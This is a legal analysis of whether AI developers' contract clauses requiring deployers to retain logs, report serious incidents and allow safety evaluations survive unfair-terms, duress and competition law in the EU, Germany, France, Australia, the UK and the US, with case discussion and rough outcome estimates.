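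Developers could also rely on the exclusion for terms that define the contract's main subject matter and for the adequacy of the price. Anthropic, for example, might argue that it sells a covered model *with* retention, at a price that reflects this. In *Kásler* (2014), the EU's Court of Justice read a similar exclusion in consumer law narrowly, limiting it to the essential obligations that characterise a contract. A deployer pays for the model's answers, so the developer would struggle to present retention as one of those obligations unless the price visibly depended on sharing data, for example through a discount for customers who allow retention.

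The three parts of the sample clause fit Article 13 less well than developer-run monitoring does. Part (a) makes the firm keep logs but does not let the developer see them, so it is doubtful whether it concerns "access to and the use of data" at all. Part (b) requires a report, which contains data in the broad sense, but it is essentially a duty to notify. Part (c) fits best, because someone evaluating a live system is likely to see its prompts, settings and records.

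### Whether safety retention is "significantly detrimental"

If the article applies, the firm would want to rely on the presumption against terms that let the developer use its data in a "significantly detrimental" way. The Act specifically mentions commercially sensitive data and trade secrets. The firm's prompts may contain patients' records and the detailed instructions that make its summaries better than a rival's. Storing the prompts gives attackers another place to steal them from, and Anthropic's support pages set no maximum retention period for data that its systems flag. The detriment would be greater if the developer also sold software to hospitals.

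On the other side, Anthropic keeps the data for safety, usually only briefly, and restricts who can read it. Mondaq's *The EU Data Act has taken effect* gives a much more extreme example, in which a service provider can share a customer's sensitive data with the customer's competitors. A developer could also try to rebut the presumption with figures on how many attacks it had caught by retaining data.

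Industry practice is inconclusive. SpaceXSI offers business customers zero data retention, so a deployer can argue that a responsible developer does not need to store prompts. But Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceXSI all reserve some right to monitor, and when good companies differ, it is hard to show that one of them grossly deviates from good practice. A clause that allowed retention for safety, with a short period and controls on who can read the data, would probably survive, but one that allowed the developer to keep prompts indefinitely for "any business purpose" probably would not.

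### The article that Parliament wanted in the AI Act

The European Parliament tried to give small firms broader protection in the AI Act. Neither the Commission's 2021 proposal nor the Council's 2022 position had an article on unfair terms. In June 2023 Parliament adopted amendments that included a new Article 28a, on unfair terms "unilaterally imposed" on a small or medium-sized enterprise or a start-up.

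The article borrowed heavily from the Data Act but was not limited to data. It covered terms on the supply of tools, services, components or processes for high-risk AI systems, and on remedies for breach. A term would have been unfair if it grossly deviated from good commercial practice, impaired the small firm's ability to protect its commercial interest in the information concerned, or created a significant imbalance between the parties. The last test is close to the one for consumers and much easier to meet than gross deviation. A term that shifted the AI Act's fines from one party to the other would also have been unfair.

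Parliament and the Council reached a deal in December 2023, and the Act published in July 2024 contains no such article. Instead, Article 25(4) requires a written agreement between a high-risk system's provider and its suppliers, and lets the AI Office recommend voluntary model terms for those agreements. The final text does not explain the omission. The legislators had agreed on the Data Act in the meantime, which may have made a second article on unfair terms seem unnecessary, although the Data Act's scope is different.

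The sample firm is small enough to have qualified, and Article 28a would have covered all three parts of the clause if the firm's product was high-risk. Part (c) would have been hard to defend against the significant-imbalance test. But Article 28a also required an attempt to negotiate, so it would not have helped a firm whose engineer just clicked to accept the terms.

### German control of standard terms

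German law is much stricter with standard terms between businesses. Sections 305 to 310 of the Civil Code cover terms that one party wrote for repeated use and presented to the other. They protect a business of any size, even if it did not try to negotiate. Section 310 exempts business contracts from most of the detailed consumer rules, but section 307 still invalidates a term that unreasonably disadvantages the other party, contrary to good faith.

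A court will usually find such a disadvantage if the term conflicts with the basic idea of the statutory rule it replaces, or restricts essential rights so much that it endangers the contract's purpose. Unclear drafting can be enough by itself. Terms that define the service or its price are exempt from the fairness test, but they must still be clear.

The deployer has to show that the terms are standard terms and that they disadvantage it unreasonably. If the developer says that the parties negotiated a term individually, it has to prove that it was seriously willing to change that term, which is hard to do. A court that finds a term invalid strikes it out completely and applies the ordinary statutory rules instead. It will not, for example, reduce a five-year logging period to a reasonable six months.

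The Data Act makes it slightly uncertain how far this protection still covers terms about data. One of its recitals says member states should not keep additional national requirements on matters within the Act's scope. A developer could argue that Article 13 has therefore replaced section 307 for such terms. The firm could answer with another recital, which preserves national contract law unless the Act provides otherwise. Bundesnetzagentur describes the two regimes as similar and does not suggest that one has displaced the other.

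A foreign developer can usually avoid section 307 by choosing another country's law, as Anthropic does. The section is more likely to apply to a contract with a German reseller, or to the firm's own contracts with German hospitals. If the firm copied the developer's duties into its standard terms, a hospital could challenge them under section 307, but the firm would still owe them to the developer under Irish or Californian law. Germany's governing parties agreed in 2025 to relax the rules for contracts between large companies, but that plan would not affect a firm with 60 employees.

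### France and Australia

France has two rules against significant imbalance. Article 1171 of the Civil Code protects any party to a contract whose terms the other side fixed in advance and would not negotiate. A court treats an unbalanced non-negotiable term as though it had never been written, unless the term sets the main subject matter or price. Article L. 442-1 of the Commercial Code bars a company from subjecting, or trying to subject, a business partner to unbalanced obligations. The economy minister can also sue under it and seek a fine of up to the highest of €5 million, 5% of the company's French turnover or three times its gain.

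Under both rules, the complaining party normally has to prove the imbalance. A term can bind only one side without being unbalanced. In 2022 the Court of Cassation, France's highest civil court, upheld a one-sided termination clause in an equipment lease because the two parties' obligations were different in kind. A developer could similarly argue that only the deployer can report harm at a hospital, because only the deployer hears about it. The argument is less convincing for part (c), since the deployer has just as much reason to want information about the developer's model and gets no right to evaluate it.

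Australia's rules are probably the most favourable to a small deployer. Since November 2023 they have covered standard-form contracts in which at least one business has fewer than 100 employees or an annual turnover below A$10 million, whatever the contract is worth. A business of the sample firm's size would qualify on headcount alone. The rules apply to most terms, but not to those that set the upfront price, define the main subject matter, or are required or expressly permitted by law.

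A term is unfair if it causes a significant imbalance, is not reasonably necessary to protect the stronger party's legitimate interests, and would cause detriment if that party relied on it. The developer has the burden of proving that the contract is not standard-form and that the term is reasonably necessary. It could probably justify part (b) by explaining that it cannot fix dangerous faults it never hears about. For part (c), it would have to explain why it needs two evaluations a year even when nothing has gone wrong.

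Under Australian law, an unfair term is void, and since 2023 a company that includes one in a standard contract also risks a penalty. The maximum penalty is at least A$50 million. A foreign developer can't avoid these rules by choosing Californian law to govern the contract. In *Karpik v Carnival* (2023), Australia's High Court applied them to a cruise contract made overseas because the company carried on business in Australia.

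### Why the UK's statute mostly misses these duties

For businesses, the UK's Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977 mainly controls terms by which a party excludes or limits its own liability, not unfair terms in general. Section 3, which protects a business that contracts on the other side's written standard terms, also covers terms that allow the other side to perform in a substantially different way from what was reasonably expected, or not to perform at all. Such terms are effective only if they were reasonable when the parties made the contract, and the party relying on them has to prove it.

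The sample clause does none of this, because it adds to the firm's duties and leaves the developer's liability and performance unchanged. In *Paragon Finance v Nash*, the Court of Appeal similarly held that the Act did not apply to a lender's power to raise interest rates, since the power affected the borrower's performance and not the lender's. English law has no other general test of fairness for contracts between businesses.

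Three related terms could still fall under the Act. One is a clause that bars the firm from claiming against the developer unless it reports an incident within 72 hours. This would count as limiting the developer's liability, because the Act covers terms that attach onerous conditions to a claim. In *Green v Cade* (1978), a court applying a similar test in an earlier statute refused to enforce a requirement that farmers complain about seed potatoes within three days, since an inspection could not have revealed the virus in them. A fault in a medical summary can be just as hard to spot.

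The Act could also apply to a clause that lets the developer suspend the service over a trivial gap in the logs, and to a cap on damages for leaking them. In *St Albans v ICL* (1996), the Court of Appeal held a software supplier liable for more than its £100,000 cap because the cap was unreasonable given the supplier's resources and its £50 million insurance. But these protections do not apply if English law governs the contract only because the parties chose it. They also do not normally apply to a contract governed by Irish law, such as Anthropic's contract with its direct UK customers, unless the developer chose that law mainly to avoid the Act.

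### Unconscionability in the United States

US courts can refuse to enforce a term that is *unconscionable*, meaning unfair both in how it was obtained and in what it says. In California, section 1670.5 of the Civil Code applies this doctrine to all contracts, including those between businesses. The party challenging the term must prove that it was both procedurally and substantively unconscionable when the contract was made. *Procedural* unconscionability concerns whether one side had no real chance to negotiate or the other hid the term in a long document. *Substantive* unconscionability concerns whether the term is overly harsh or one-sided.

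The California Supreme Court's sliding scale in *Armendariz* (2000) requires both procedural and substantive unconscionability, but not to the same degree. The harsher the term, the less evidence of unfair bargaining is needed. Standard terms that the weaker party can't negotiate normally involve some procedural unconscionability, so most of the dispute is about whether the term itself is too harsh. If the court finds a term unconscionable, it can strike it out, limit how it applies or, in a bad case, refuse to enforce the whole contract.

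*A & M Produce v. FMC* (1982) is the leading Californian case in which a business won an unfair-terms challenge. A farming company new to growing tomatoes bought a tomato-sorting machine from FMC, a large manufacturer, for about $32,000. The machine could not keep up with the harvest, and tomatoes spoiled. FMC had stated on the back of its order form that it gave no warranties and would not pay for consequential losses such as a ruined crop.

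The Court of Appeal held that FMC could not rely on either clause. On procedure, it noted that the companies were very different in size, that FMC used a standard form, and that its salespeople had not pointed out the terms on the back to the farmer. On content, it considered who could have prevented the loss. FMC knew what the machine could do and the farmer didn't, so it was unreasonable to make the farmer bear the whole risk. A buyer of such a machine would also expect some enforceable promise that it worked.

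The sample firm could argue that its position when it accepted the developer's terms was like the farmer's. It is a small company that dealt with a large one on a standard form, and perhaps nobody pointed out part (c). But the court's reasoning about content favours the developer, at least for part (b). When a hospital's patient is injured, the firm is likely to hear about it first and can report it easily. A reporting duty therefore falls on the party best able to carry it out, whereas FMC's clauses did the opposite.

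Businesses usually lose unfair-terms arguments. In *Morris v. Redwood Empire Bancorp* (2005), a small-business owner challenged a $150 fee for ending a contract for card-payment services. The California court rejected the claim, partly because he could have found the service elsewhere. Franchisees have had more success, particularly against arbitration clauses. In *Nagrampa v. MailCoups* (2006), the Ninth Circuit refused to make a California franchisee arbitrate in Boston. All of these cases concerned money or the right to sue, so they give little guidance on a duty to keep records or provide information, which a court may see as a normal part of doing business.

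Newman and Sawicki found that a substantial majority of the AI terms they studied tightly cap damages and exclude claims for negligence. Those clauses are much closer to FMC's than the sample clause is. Newman and Sawicki recommend that legislators void some one-sided terms outright. They also recommend that legislators consider penalties for companies that use them, because even a void term can deter customers who don't know it is void. Australia's rules already combine voiding with penalties.

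### The sample clause under three laws

The percentages below are rough estimates of how likely a court would be to strike out each duty as unfair, assuming the clause is part of the contract and the named law governs it. They are rough because no court has ruled on a clause like this. The German figures are for section 307.

| Duty | Germany | England | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Keep logs for 30 days | 15% | Under 2% | Under 5% |
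| (b) Report serious incidents within 72 hours | 10% | Under 2% | Under 5% |
| (c) Allow two evaluations a year | 65% | Under 5% | 15% |

Keeping 30 days of logs costs the firm little and would help it investigate its own failures. In Germany, the main risk to the clause is its vague wording, because courts testing a standard term can adopt the reading that is worst for the customer. If "logs of its use" includes the full text of patients' records, the duty conflicts with data protection law and looks unreasonable. Californian courts prefer a reading that makes a contract lawful, so the same vagueness makes the clause easier to uphold there.

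*Incident reports.* Part (b) is narrow, and its deadline starts only once the firm knows of the incident. Under German contract law, each party must already show some regard for the other's interests, so even without the clause a court might imply a similar duty to warn the developer about a dangerous fault. The firm's best objection is that the clause doesn't stop the developer from using the report against it in a dispute over who pays. This disadvantages the firm, but probably not seriously enough to invalidate the duty.

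*Evaluation.* Part (c) does not require suspicion of a fault and sets no rules on notice, cost, confidentiality or what the evaluator may see. The developer could appoint one of the firm's competitors. German legislation generally allows one party to inspect another's property only if there is some indication of a claim, so two inspections a year without cause depart a long way from the statutory model. German courts do not narrow unfair standard terms to make them valid, so they would be unlikely to add the missing limits to part (c). They could still enforce parts (a) and (b), which make sense without it.

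A Californian court could keep the clause in force but require reasonable notice and confidentiality, either by limiting the clause under section 1670.5 or through the duty of good faith that California implies into every contract. The firm would also find it harder to show unfair bargaining if it could have bought a similar model without such a clause. In England, the firm's better argument is still the one from *Blu-Sky*, that part (c) never became part of the contract.

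If the firm is based in the EU, it could also use Article 13 of the Data Act, but only if it asked the developer to change the clause before accepting it. The chance of defeating part (a) or (b) that way is perhaps 5%, since neither clearly concerns access to data and neither is close to grossly unfair. For part (c) it might be 35%, and higher if the developer sells competing health software.

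## Whether pressure to accept makes the condition voidable or unlawful

A deployer that loses the argument about a condition's wording can still object that the developer pressured it into agreeing. In contract law, the objection is *economic duress*, which is illegitimate commercial pressure that makes a contract *voidable*. A voidable contract stands until the pressured party undoes it. Competition law separately restricts what a company with great market power may demand from its customers.

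Offering terms on a take-it-or-leave-it basis is not duress, because a company can normally refuse to sell to anyone and so can also name the terms on which it will sell. English law has no general rule against exploiting unequal bargaining power, and American law also starts from the freedom to refuse to sell. A small deployer that badly needs a model and gets no chance to negotiate is in a weak bargaining position, but that alone does not establish duress.

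### Lawful threats by a dominant supplier

To undo a contract for economic duress in England, the deployer must prove that the developer applied illegitimate pressure, that this pressure was a significant cause of the agreement, and that the deployer had no reasonable alternative. The outcome usually depends on whether the pressure was illegitimate. Courts often find that a threat to break a contract is illegitimate, but very rarely find this of a threat to do something lawful.

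In the leading case on lawful threats, the UK Supreme Court's *Pakistan International Airline Corporation v Times Travel (UK) Ltd* (2021), the travel agent's position was similar to that of a deployer that has built its product on one model. Times Travel, based in Birmingham, depended almost entirely on selling tickets for the only airline that flew directly between the UK and Pakistan. Several agents were claiming unpaid commission from the airline. In September 2012 the airline gave notice that it would end Times Travel's contract at the end of October. Three days later it cut the agent's fortnightly allocation from 300 tickets to 60, which would soon have put the agent out of business. The contract allowed both steps. The airline then offered a new contract that required Times Travel to give up its claims for past commission, and refused a Times Travel director's request to take a draft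 away and get legal advice. Times Travel signed, and in 2014 it sued for the commission, with a main claim of about £1.2 million.

The trial judge found duress, but the Court of Appeal and the Supreme Court did not. Lord Hodge, speaking for four of the five justices, identified only two situations in which English courts had treated lawful pressure as duress. In the first, somebody exploits knowledge of a crime committed by the victim or a close relative. In the second, a company facing a legal claim uses reprehensible means to manoeuvre the claimant into a weak position, and then makes the claimant drop the claim.

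Lord Hodge's example of such manoeuvring was a case in which shipowners broke a contract to carry scrap metal to China. They promised the charterers a replacement ship and full compensation. When the charterers had run out of time to look elsewhere, the owners refused to provide the replacement unless the charterers waived their claims. The airline had exploited its monopoly, but Lord Hodge found that it had not done anything comparable to what the shipowners did.

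Lord Burrows agreed with the result for a different reason. He thought the crucial question was whether the airline genuinely believed it had a defence to the commission claims. The trial judge had accepted that the airline believed this about the largest claim, and had not found bad faith on the others. If the airline had known that it owed the money, Lord Burrows, unlike Lord Hodge, would have found duress, because the airline had also deliberately made the agent more vulnerable by cutting its ticket allocation.

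The two judges also disagreed about *CTN Cash and Carry v Gallaher* (1994). Gallaher, the only distributor of several popular cigarette brands, delivered £17,000 worth of cigarettes to the wrong warehouse, and thieves took them. Gallaher honestly but wrongly believed that the customer had to bear the loss, and threatened to stop giving it credit on future orders. The customer paid, then failed to get the money back, because Gallaher was free to refuse credit for any reason or none. Lord Burrows thought the customer would have won if Gallaher had known nothing was due, but Lord Hodge thought it would still have lost.

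This disagreement would rarely affect an access condition. Both judges accepted that a supplier can demand something it has no existing right to as a condition of a new contract, and a duty to keep logs is normally a demand of this kind. The disagreement would matter if the developer said the existing contract already required evaluations, knowing this was false, or if it made the deployer waive a legal claim, for example over prompts the developer had stored after promising not to. Lower courts are likely to follow Lord Hodge on both points because he spoke for the majority.

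### Threats to break a contract

The classic American case is *Austin Instrument v Loral Corp* (1971), decided by the New York Court of Appeals. Loral had a $6 million contract to make radar sets for the US Navy and bought 23 kinds of precision gear parts from Austin. When Loral won a second Navy contract, Austin demanded the order for all 40 parts Loral needed and higher prices under the existing contract, including for parts already delivered. It then stopped deliveries. Loral asked all 10 of its approved suppliers for the parts, but none could deliver in time, and late delivery would have exposed it to damages and possible cancellation by the Navy. Loral gave in and later sued for about $22,250, the price increases on the first contract.

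Loral won by four votes to three. The majority held that a threat to break a contract does not by itself amount to duress. The buyer must also be unable to get the goods elsewhere, and an ordinary claim for breach must be an inadequate remedy. The majority found that Loral met both requirements, and noted that suing Austin would not have produced any gears. The dissenting judges pointed out that a trade register listed many other suppliers whom Loral had not approached. A deployer in a similar dispute should therefore record which other models it tried and why each was unsuitable.

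California courts apply a similar test. In *Rich & Whillock v. Ashton Development* (1984), two building companies owed an excavation firm about $72,000 but made a final offer of $50,000, knowing that the firm faced ruin without the money. The firm accepted and signed a release. The court still let it recover the rest, because the companies had no honest reason to dispute the debt.

English law sometimes treats a threatened breach of contract as legitimate pressure. In *DSND Subsea v Petroleum Geo-Services* (2000), a contractor suspended work until its customer agreed to new terms on indemnities and insurance. The High Court regarded this as reasonable behaviour by a contractor acting in good faith in a very difficult situation. A developer might make the same argument if it found attackers working through its customers' accounts and suspended access until customers accepted monitoring. The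 argument would be weaker for a routine evaluation programme, which could wait until the contract's renewal.

The pressured party must also act promptly once the pressure ends. In *The Atlantic Baron* (1979), a shipbuilder made a buyer pay an extra 10% by threatening not to finish a tanker. The English court found duress, but the buyer lost because it waited about eight months after delivery to claim the money back. Loral waited a year, but the New York court excused the delay because Loral reasonably feared another stoppage until the last gears arrived.

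The end of the pressure is harder to identify when a deployer still depends on the model. If the deployer keeps using the service for two years without objecting, a court may conclude that it has accepted the condition. The deployer should therefore protest in writing when it agrees, and sue once it can safely move to another model.

### New models, renewals and mid-term cut-offs

| Threat unless the deployer accepts the condition | Is the threat lawful? | Likely result |
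|---|---|---|
| The developer will withhold a new model | Yes, unless the contract promises new models | No duress |
| The developer will not renew the contract | Yes, unless the deployer has a right to renew | No duress, unless the developer also behaved reprehensibly |
| The developer will cut off a service already paid for, in mid-term | No, unless the contract allows it | Possible duress if the deployer cannot switch in time |

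A developer that withholds a new model leaves the deployer with what it already had. The deployer may lose business to competitors with the better model, which gives it a reason to want the contract but is not evidence of illegitimate pressure. Most customers who disliked Anthropic's retention rule could stay on older models, so a duress claim would have been very weak.

Refusing to renew can do much more damage, because the deployer may have to rebuild its product. But the deployer had no right to the service after the contract ended, and *Times Travel* shows that a lawful refusal is not illegitimate even if it could put the other party out of business.

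Cutting off a service mid-term is different because the deployer has already bought the right to use it. The deployer may have promised the service to hospitals for the same period, as Loral had promised radar sets to the Navy. The developer would be using its own breach of contract to obtain a concession it could have asked for before signing.

Much depends on the termination clause, however. Anthropic can terminate on 30 days' notice, which is very close to the month's notice in *Times Travel*. It could therefore lawfully threaten to terminate unless the customer accepted a new logging duty, even halfway through a year for which the customer had budgeted. Paying in advance might entitle the customer to a refund, but would not by itself extend the contract. A deployer has a much better chance of challenging the new duty if the developer can terminate only for a serious breach.

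American law leaves slightly more room to challenge a lawful threat. The *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, an influential summary of US contract law, treats a threat as improper if it breaches the duty of good faith under an existing contract. A deployer could argue that a developer abused its termination right by using it to extract an unrelated concession. But in *Carma v. Marathon* (1992), the California Supreme Court allowed a landlord to use an express termination right to take the profit from its tenant's proposed sublease. A developer that uses an express termination right would rely on that decision.

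### Abuse of dependence in France, Belgium and Italy

Some European countries protect a business that depends on one supplier, even if that supplier does not dominate the market. France does so in both contract law and competition law. Under Article 1143 of the Civil Code, a dependent party can have a contract annulled if the other side abused that dependence to obtain a commitment the party would not otherwise have given, and gained a "manifestly excessive" advantage. Thirty days of logs would hardly be an excessive advantage, but free access to a deployer's product might be if the developer planned to copy it.

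Article L. 420-2 of the French Commercial Code also prohibits the abuse of economic dependence, but only if the abuse could affect how competition works or the structure of the market. Courts have interpreted dependence strictly, so a company that chose to rely on one supplier when it had other options is unlikely to qualify as dependent.

Belgium has had a similar prohibition since August 2020. A business is dependent if it has no reasonably equivalent alternative within a reasonable time and at reasonable cost, so that its supplier can impose conditions that the supplier could not obtain in a normal market. The abuse must also be capable of affecting competition on the Belgian market or a substantial part of it. Possible abuses include refusing to deal and imposing unfair conditions, and the competition authority can fine a company up to 2% of its turnover.

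In Italy, Article 9 of Law 192 of 1998 applies when one business can create an excessive imbalance of rights and duties in its dealings with another. It prohibits unjustifiably burdensome conditions and the arbitrary interruption of a business relationship, and an agreement that carries out such abuse is void. Since 2022, Italian law has also presumed that a business is dependent if it relies on a digital platform's intermediation services and the platform plays a decisive role in reaching customers or suppliers. This presumption fits a marketplace better than a model developer, because hospitals find the sample firm through the firm's own sales staff.

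A deployer could challenge part (c) of the sample clause more easily under these laws than under English duress. It could point out that the standard terms of Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceXSI have no equivalent, which suggests that the developer obtained this right only because the deployer could not leave. The time needed to switch would then be crucial. A deployer that could move to another model in a month is probably not dependent, but one that would need a year of medical testing might be.

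Choosing Irish or Californian law to govern the contract would normally exclude the French Civil Code rule. But a company cannot escape a country's competition law by choosing foreign law if its conduct affects that country's market.

### Unfair conditions and refusal to supply under EU law

Article 102 of the EU treaty prohibits a dominant company from abusing its position, and the UK's Competition Act 1998 contains nearly the same rule. Because dominance alone is lawful, a deployer would have to show both that the developer was dominant and that the condition, or the refusal to supply without it, was an abuse.

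Article 102 specifically mentions unfair trading conditions. Since *BRT v SABAM* (1974), a case about authors' rights, the EU's Court of Justice has considered whether a condition goes further than a legitimate aim requires. In the European Commission's 1991 *Tetra Pak II* decision, the company's Italian contracts required monthly reports and allowed surprise inspections. But these duties were part of a larger set of terms that tied customers to Tetra Pak's machines, cartons and repairs. A duty to report only serious injuries would do much less to keep rivals out.

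In *Meta v Bundeskartellamt* (2023), the Court of Justice held that a competition authority can consider a breach of the GDPR when deciding whether a dominant company has abused its position, but must cooperate with the privacy regulators. Germany's competition authority had ordered Facebook to stop requiring people who used its service to let it combine their data from other websites and apps. Dominance does not by itself make users' consent invalid, but it is an important factor in deciding whether they consented freely. Users must be able to refuse data processing that the service does not need without giving up the service altogether. If necessary, the company can charge an appropriate fee for an equivalent version without that processing.

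If a dominant developer required retention of patients' data, a deployer could cite this case, especially if the retention also violated the GDPR. The deployer could argue that an older model with zero retention is not an equivalent version. The developer could reply that it needs the data to detect misuse, whereas Facebook wanted the data largely for personalised advertising. The case also concerned consumers' consent, so it is only an indirect guide to what one business may demand from another.

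The traditional test for refusal to supply is strict. In *Bronner* (1998), a small Austrian newspaper wanted to use a larger rival's home-delivery network. The Court of Justice held that a refusal would be an abuse only if it was likely to eliminate all competition from the newspaper, if the network was indispensable to the newspaper's business, and if the rival had no objective justification.

The Court of Justice relaxed this test for open platforms in the *Android Auto* case (2025). The Italian competition authority had fined Google more than €100 million for refusing to make an app for finding and booking electric-car chargers work with Android Auto, Google's system for using phone apps on a car's screen. The Court held that access did not have to be indispensable, because Google had developed the platform for other companies' apps as well as its own. The refusal could be an abuse if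 the platform made the app more attractive to consumers. Google could justify refusing if access was technically impossible or would endanger the platform's security or integrity. Otherwise it had to develop a solution within a reasonable time, and could ask for fair payment.

A developer that sells access to its model has likewise opened it to other companies, so a court might not require a deployer to prove that the model is indispensable. The deployer would still have to show that the refusal could harm competition, not just its own business. The sample firm would have a stronger case if the developer sold competing software to hospitals and used evaluations to delay the firm's product.

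### What the deployer and the developer would have to prove

A deployer first has to define the market. It might propose a narrow one, such as the most capable models available for handling medical records in Europe. The usual test is whether a small but lasting price increase, often 5% to 10%, would be unprofitable because too many customers would switch. For an access condition, a court could look instead at how many customers left when the developer started requiring logs. Platforms such as Amazon Bedrock, which offer several developers' models through one account, make a narrow market harder to defend.

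EU courts generally presume that a company with at least 50% of a market is dominant, and the Commission has said that dominance is unlikely below 40%. *Opinion 26-A-05 of July 17, 2026* (2026), from the French competition regulator, the Autorité de la concurrence, reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic together had more than 84% of the global market for AI agents in May 2026. An equal split would give each about 28%, well below 40%, but the combined figure does not show whether one of them is much larger. It also covers agents, many of them sold to individuals, rather than businesses' access to models.

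Three large developers could be collectively dominant only if they behaved as a single entity on the market. Their rules on retention differ, which suggests that they do not, and a deployer that objects to one developer's approach can often buy from another.

The competition may be less healthy than it looks. *AI Antitrust* (Bologa, 2026) describes high switching costs, rising barriers to entry and a few platforms that dominate distribution. Many deployers could use open-weight models instead, but they would still need computing hardware and a place to download the model. Nvidia's $12.93 billion deal to buy Hugging Face, a platform that distributes open models, could therefore affect them. The US Department of Justice is examining whether the deal could lock developers into Nvidia's chips, which would make open-weight models a weaker alternative to hosted ones.

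A deployer would probably fail to prove that any single frontier developer is dominant in late 2026. A regulator with access to confidential data on sales and customer switching might find dominance for a specialised use.

If the deployer proved dominance and an apparent abuse, the developer would have to prove its safety justification. *Hilti* (1991) shows that a general appeal to safety is not enough. Hilti made it difficult for customers to use rivals' nails in its nail guns, and argued that those nails were dangerous. The EU's General Court rejected the argument, partly because the UK had authorities to deal with dangerous products and Hilti had not complained to them. A developer has a better argument if no authority can see the misuse and if its condition does not exclude rivals in the way Hilti's conduct did. It should be able to produce evidence of the threat, explain why a less intrusive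 measure would not work, and show that it applies the same condition to its own products.

### The narrow American duty to deal

US antitrust law helps a deployer even less. It mainly prohibits conduct that excludes competitors, and generally allows a lawful monopolist to charge high prices or insist on harsh terms. In *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004), the Supreme Court rejected a claim that Verizon had broken antitrust law by giving rival phone companies poor access to its network. The Court confirmed that a monopolist normally has no duty to help its rivals.

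The main exception comes from *Aspen Skiing* (1985). The owner of three of the four ski areas in Aspen, Colorado, ended a joint ticket with the owner of the fourth and refused to sell its rival lift tickets even at the full retail price. The Supreme Court found this unlawful because the larger company had given up a profitable arrangement to hurt its rival. In *Trinko*, the court described *Aspen Skiing* as at or near the limit of liability.

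A deployer that lost access after refusing to keep logs would struggle to use this exception, because a deployer is usually a customer, not a rival, and the developer would still be willing to sell to it on the new terms. The deployer would have a more conventional claim if the developer made it buy a separate product, such as the developer's own log-storage service. This could be unlawful *tying*, the use of power over one product to force customers to buy another.

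A deployer could also argue that it became locked into one developer's model, which makes that model a market of its own. In *Eastman Kodak v. Image Technical Services* (1992), the Supreme Court accepted that owners of Kodak machines might be locked in to Kodak's parts and service. The argument is strongest when the supplier changes its policy after customers have committed, and much weaker when they knew about the restriction before they bought. A locked-in deployer would still have to show that the condition excluded competition.

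These rules concern a developer acting alone. If several developers agreed to impose the same logging duty, the law on agreements between competitors would apply, and nobody would have to prove dominance. Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk* reports that a senior US official wanted to hear more about possible collaborations on AI safety before deciding whether they were a problem. Developers who want a common standard should therefore get legal advice before they discuss enforcing it.

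### What competition authorities did in 2025 and 2026

The European Commission's most developed case about AI access concerns WhatsApp. In October 2025 Meta announced terms that barred general-purpose AI assistants from WhatsApp's business service, and from January 15, 2026 its own assistant was the only one available there. According to Verdict's *EC signals interim measures over Meta’s WhatsApp AI restrictions*, the Commission took the preliminary view that Meta was probably dominant in consumer messaging and was abusing that position. Italy's competition authority separately took interim measures.

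Meta then offered to readmit its rivals for a fee. *EU accuses Meta of stifling competition* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reports that the Commission considered the fee so high that it still blocked access in practice. The Commission ordered Meta to restore free access until the investigation ends, or until June 2029 at the latest. In that case AI developers were seeking access, but a deployer could use the Commission's reasoning about the fee. If a dominant developer offered access only on a condition that hospitals could not lawfully meet, the offer might amount to a refusal.

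Mondaq's *AI Tools Under The Antitrust Spotlight* describes an investigation that the Commission opened in December 2025 into whether Google imposes unfair terms on publishers by using their content in AI search features without paying them or letting them refuse.

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) opened a similar case on October 30, 2026. Its *Suspected abuse of a dominant position in relation to Meta's commercial terms* (2026) describes a concern that Meta imposes unfair trading conditions on businesses that need its platforms to reach customers. The terms could let Meta take content from those businesses' websites and use it in its AI products. The CMA must first establish that Meta is dominant, and has made no finding yet. But Meta had delayed its planned changes after talks with the CMA, and paused them two days before the case opened. A complaint to a regulator can therefore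 help a business before anyone proves an abuse.

In July 2026 the French competition regulator, the Autorité de la concurrence (2026), encouraged AI companies to use open standards and to make it easier to combine services and switch between them. It made these recommendations instead of opening a case against the developers. Following them would also reduce the pressure on deployers to accept access conditions, since a deployer that can switch quickly has less reason to accept a condition it dislikes.

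None of these actions challenges a developer's duty to accept monitoring, keep logs, report incidents or allow evaluation. They show that regulators are willing to examine AI companies' standard terms, but the main complaints are about excluding rivals or taking content.

### The sample clause at signing and in mid-term

If the health-software firm accepted the sample clause when it first bought the model, a duress claim would almost certainly fail, with perhaps a 1% chance of success in England and 2% in California. The developer threatened only not to sell, and the firm could have chosen another model before building its product. A competition claim would probably fail because the firm could not show that the developer was dominant, so a court would not need to decide whether two evaluations a year were excessive.

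Now suppose the clause was not in the original contract. The firm has paid $400,000 for a year's access, and the contract allows termination only for a serious breach. Five months into the year, the developer threatens to cut the firm off in 10 days unless it accepts the clause. Hospitals use the firm's product every day, and testing it with another model would take four months. The firm asks other developers for help, finds no quicker solution, protests in writing and clicks to accept.

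On these facts, the firm would have perhaps a 60% chance of undoing the amendment in either England or California. The 10-day threat resembles Austin's, and later compensation would not keep the hospitals' software running. The developer's best defence would be that an urgent safety problem made the pressure reasonable. It could also argue that the firm would have agreed to parts (a) and (b) anyway, because they impose little burden. That argument is weaker for part (c), which would let an outsider into the firm's product.

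In England, undoing a contract for duress normally means undoing all of it. The firm would therefore lose any discount or better model the amendment gave it, but it would also be free of all three duties, not just part (c).

If the original contract let the developer leave on 30 days' notice, and the developer gave 30 days' notice instead of 10, the chance of proving duress would fall below 5%. The firm would still face four months of testing and angry hospitals, but the developer would be threatening only what the contract allowed. Even a firm with the stronger contract could use duress to protect only the remaining seven months, because the developer could lawfully make the same clause a condition of renewal when the year ended.

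## What a developer can obtain when a deployer breaches

A developer can act on a breach only after learning of it, and some breaches show up in its own traffic. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of breaking its terms by using thousands of fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Says DeepSeek, MiniMax Distilled AI Models for Gains* (2026). The companies were allegedly practising *distillation*, or training one model on another's outputs. In June Anthropic made a similar accusation against operators linked to Alibaba, as Ofonagoro reported in *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses* (2026).

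Breaches of the sample clause leave no such trail, whether the firm deletes its logs early or fails to report the incident involving the patient with the allergy.

### Finding out and gathering evidence

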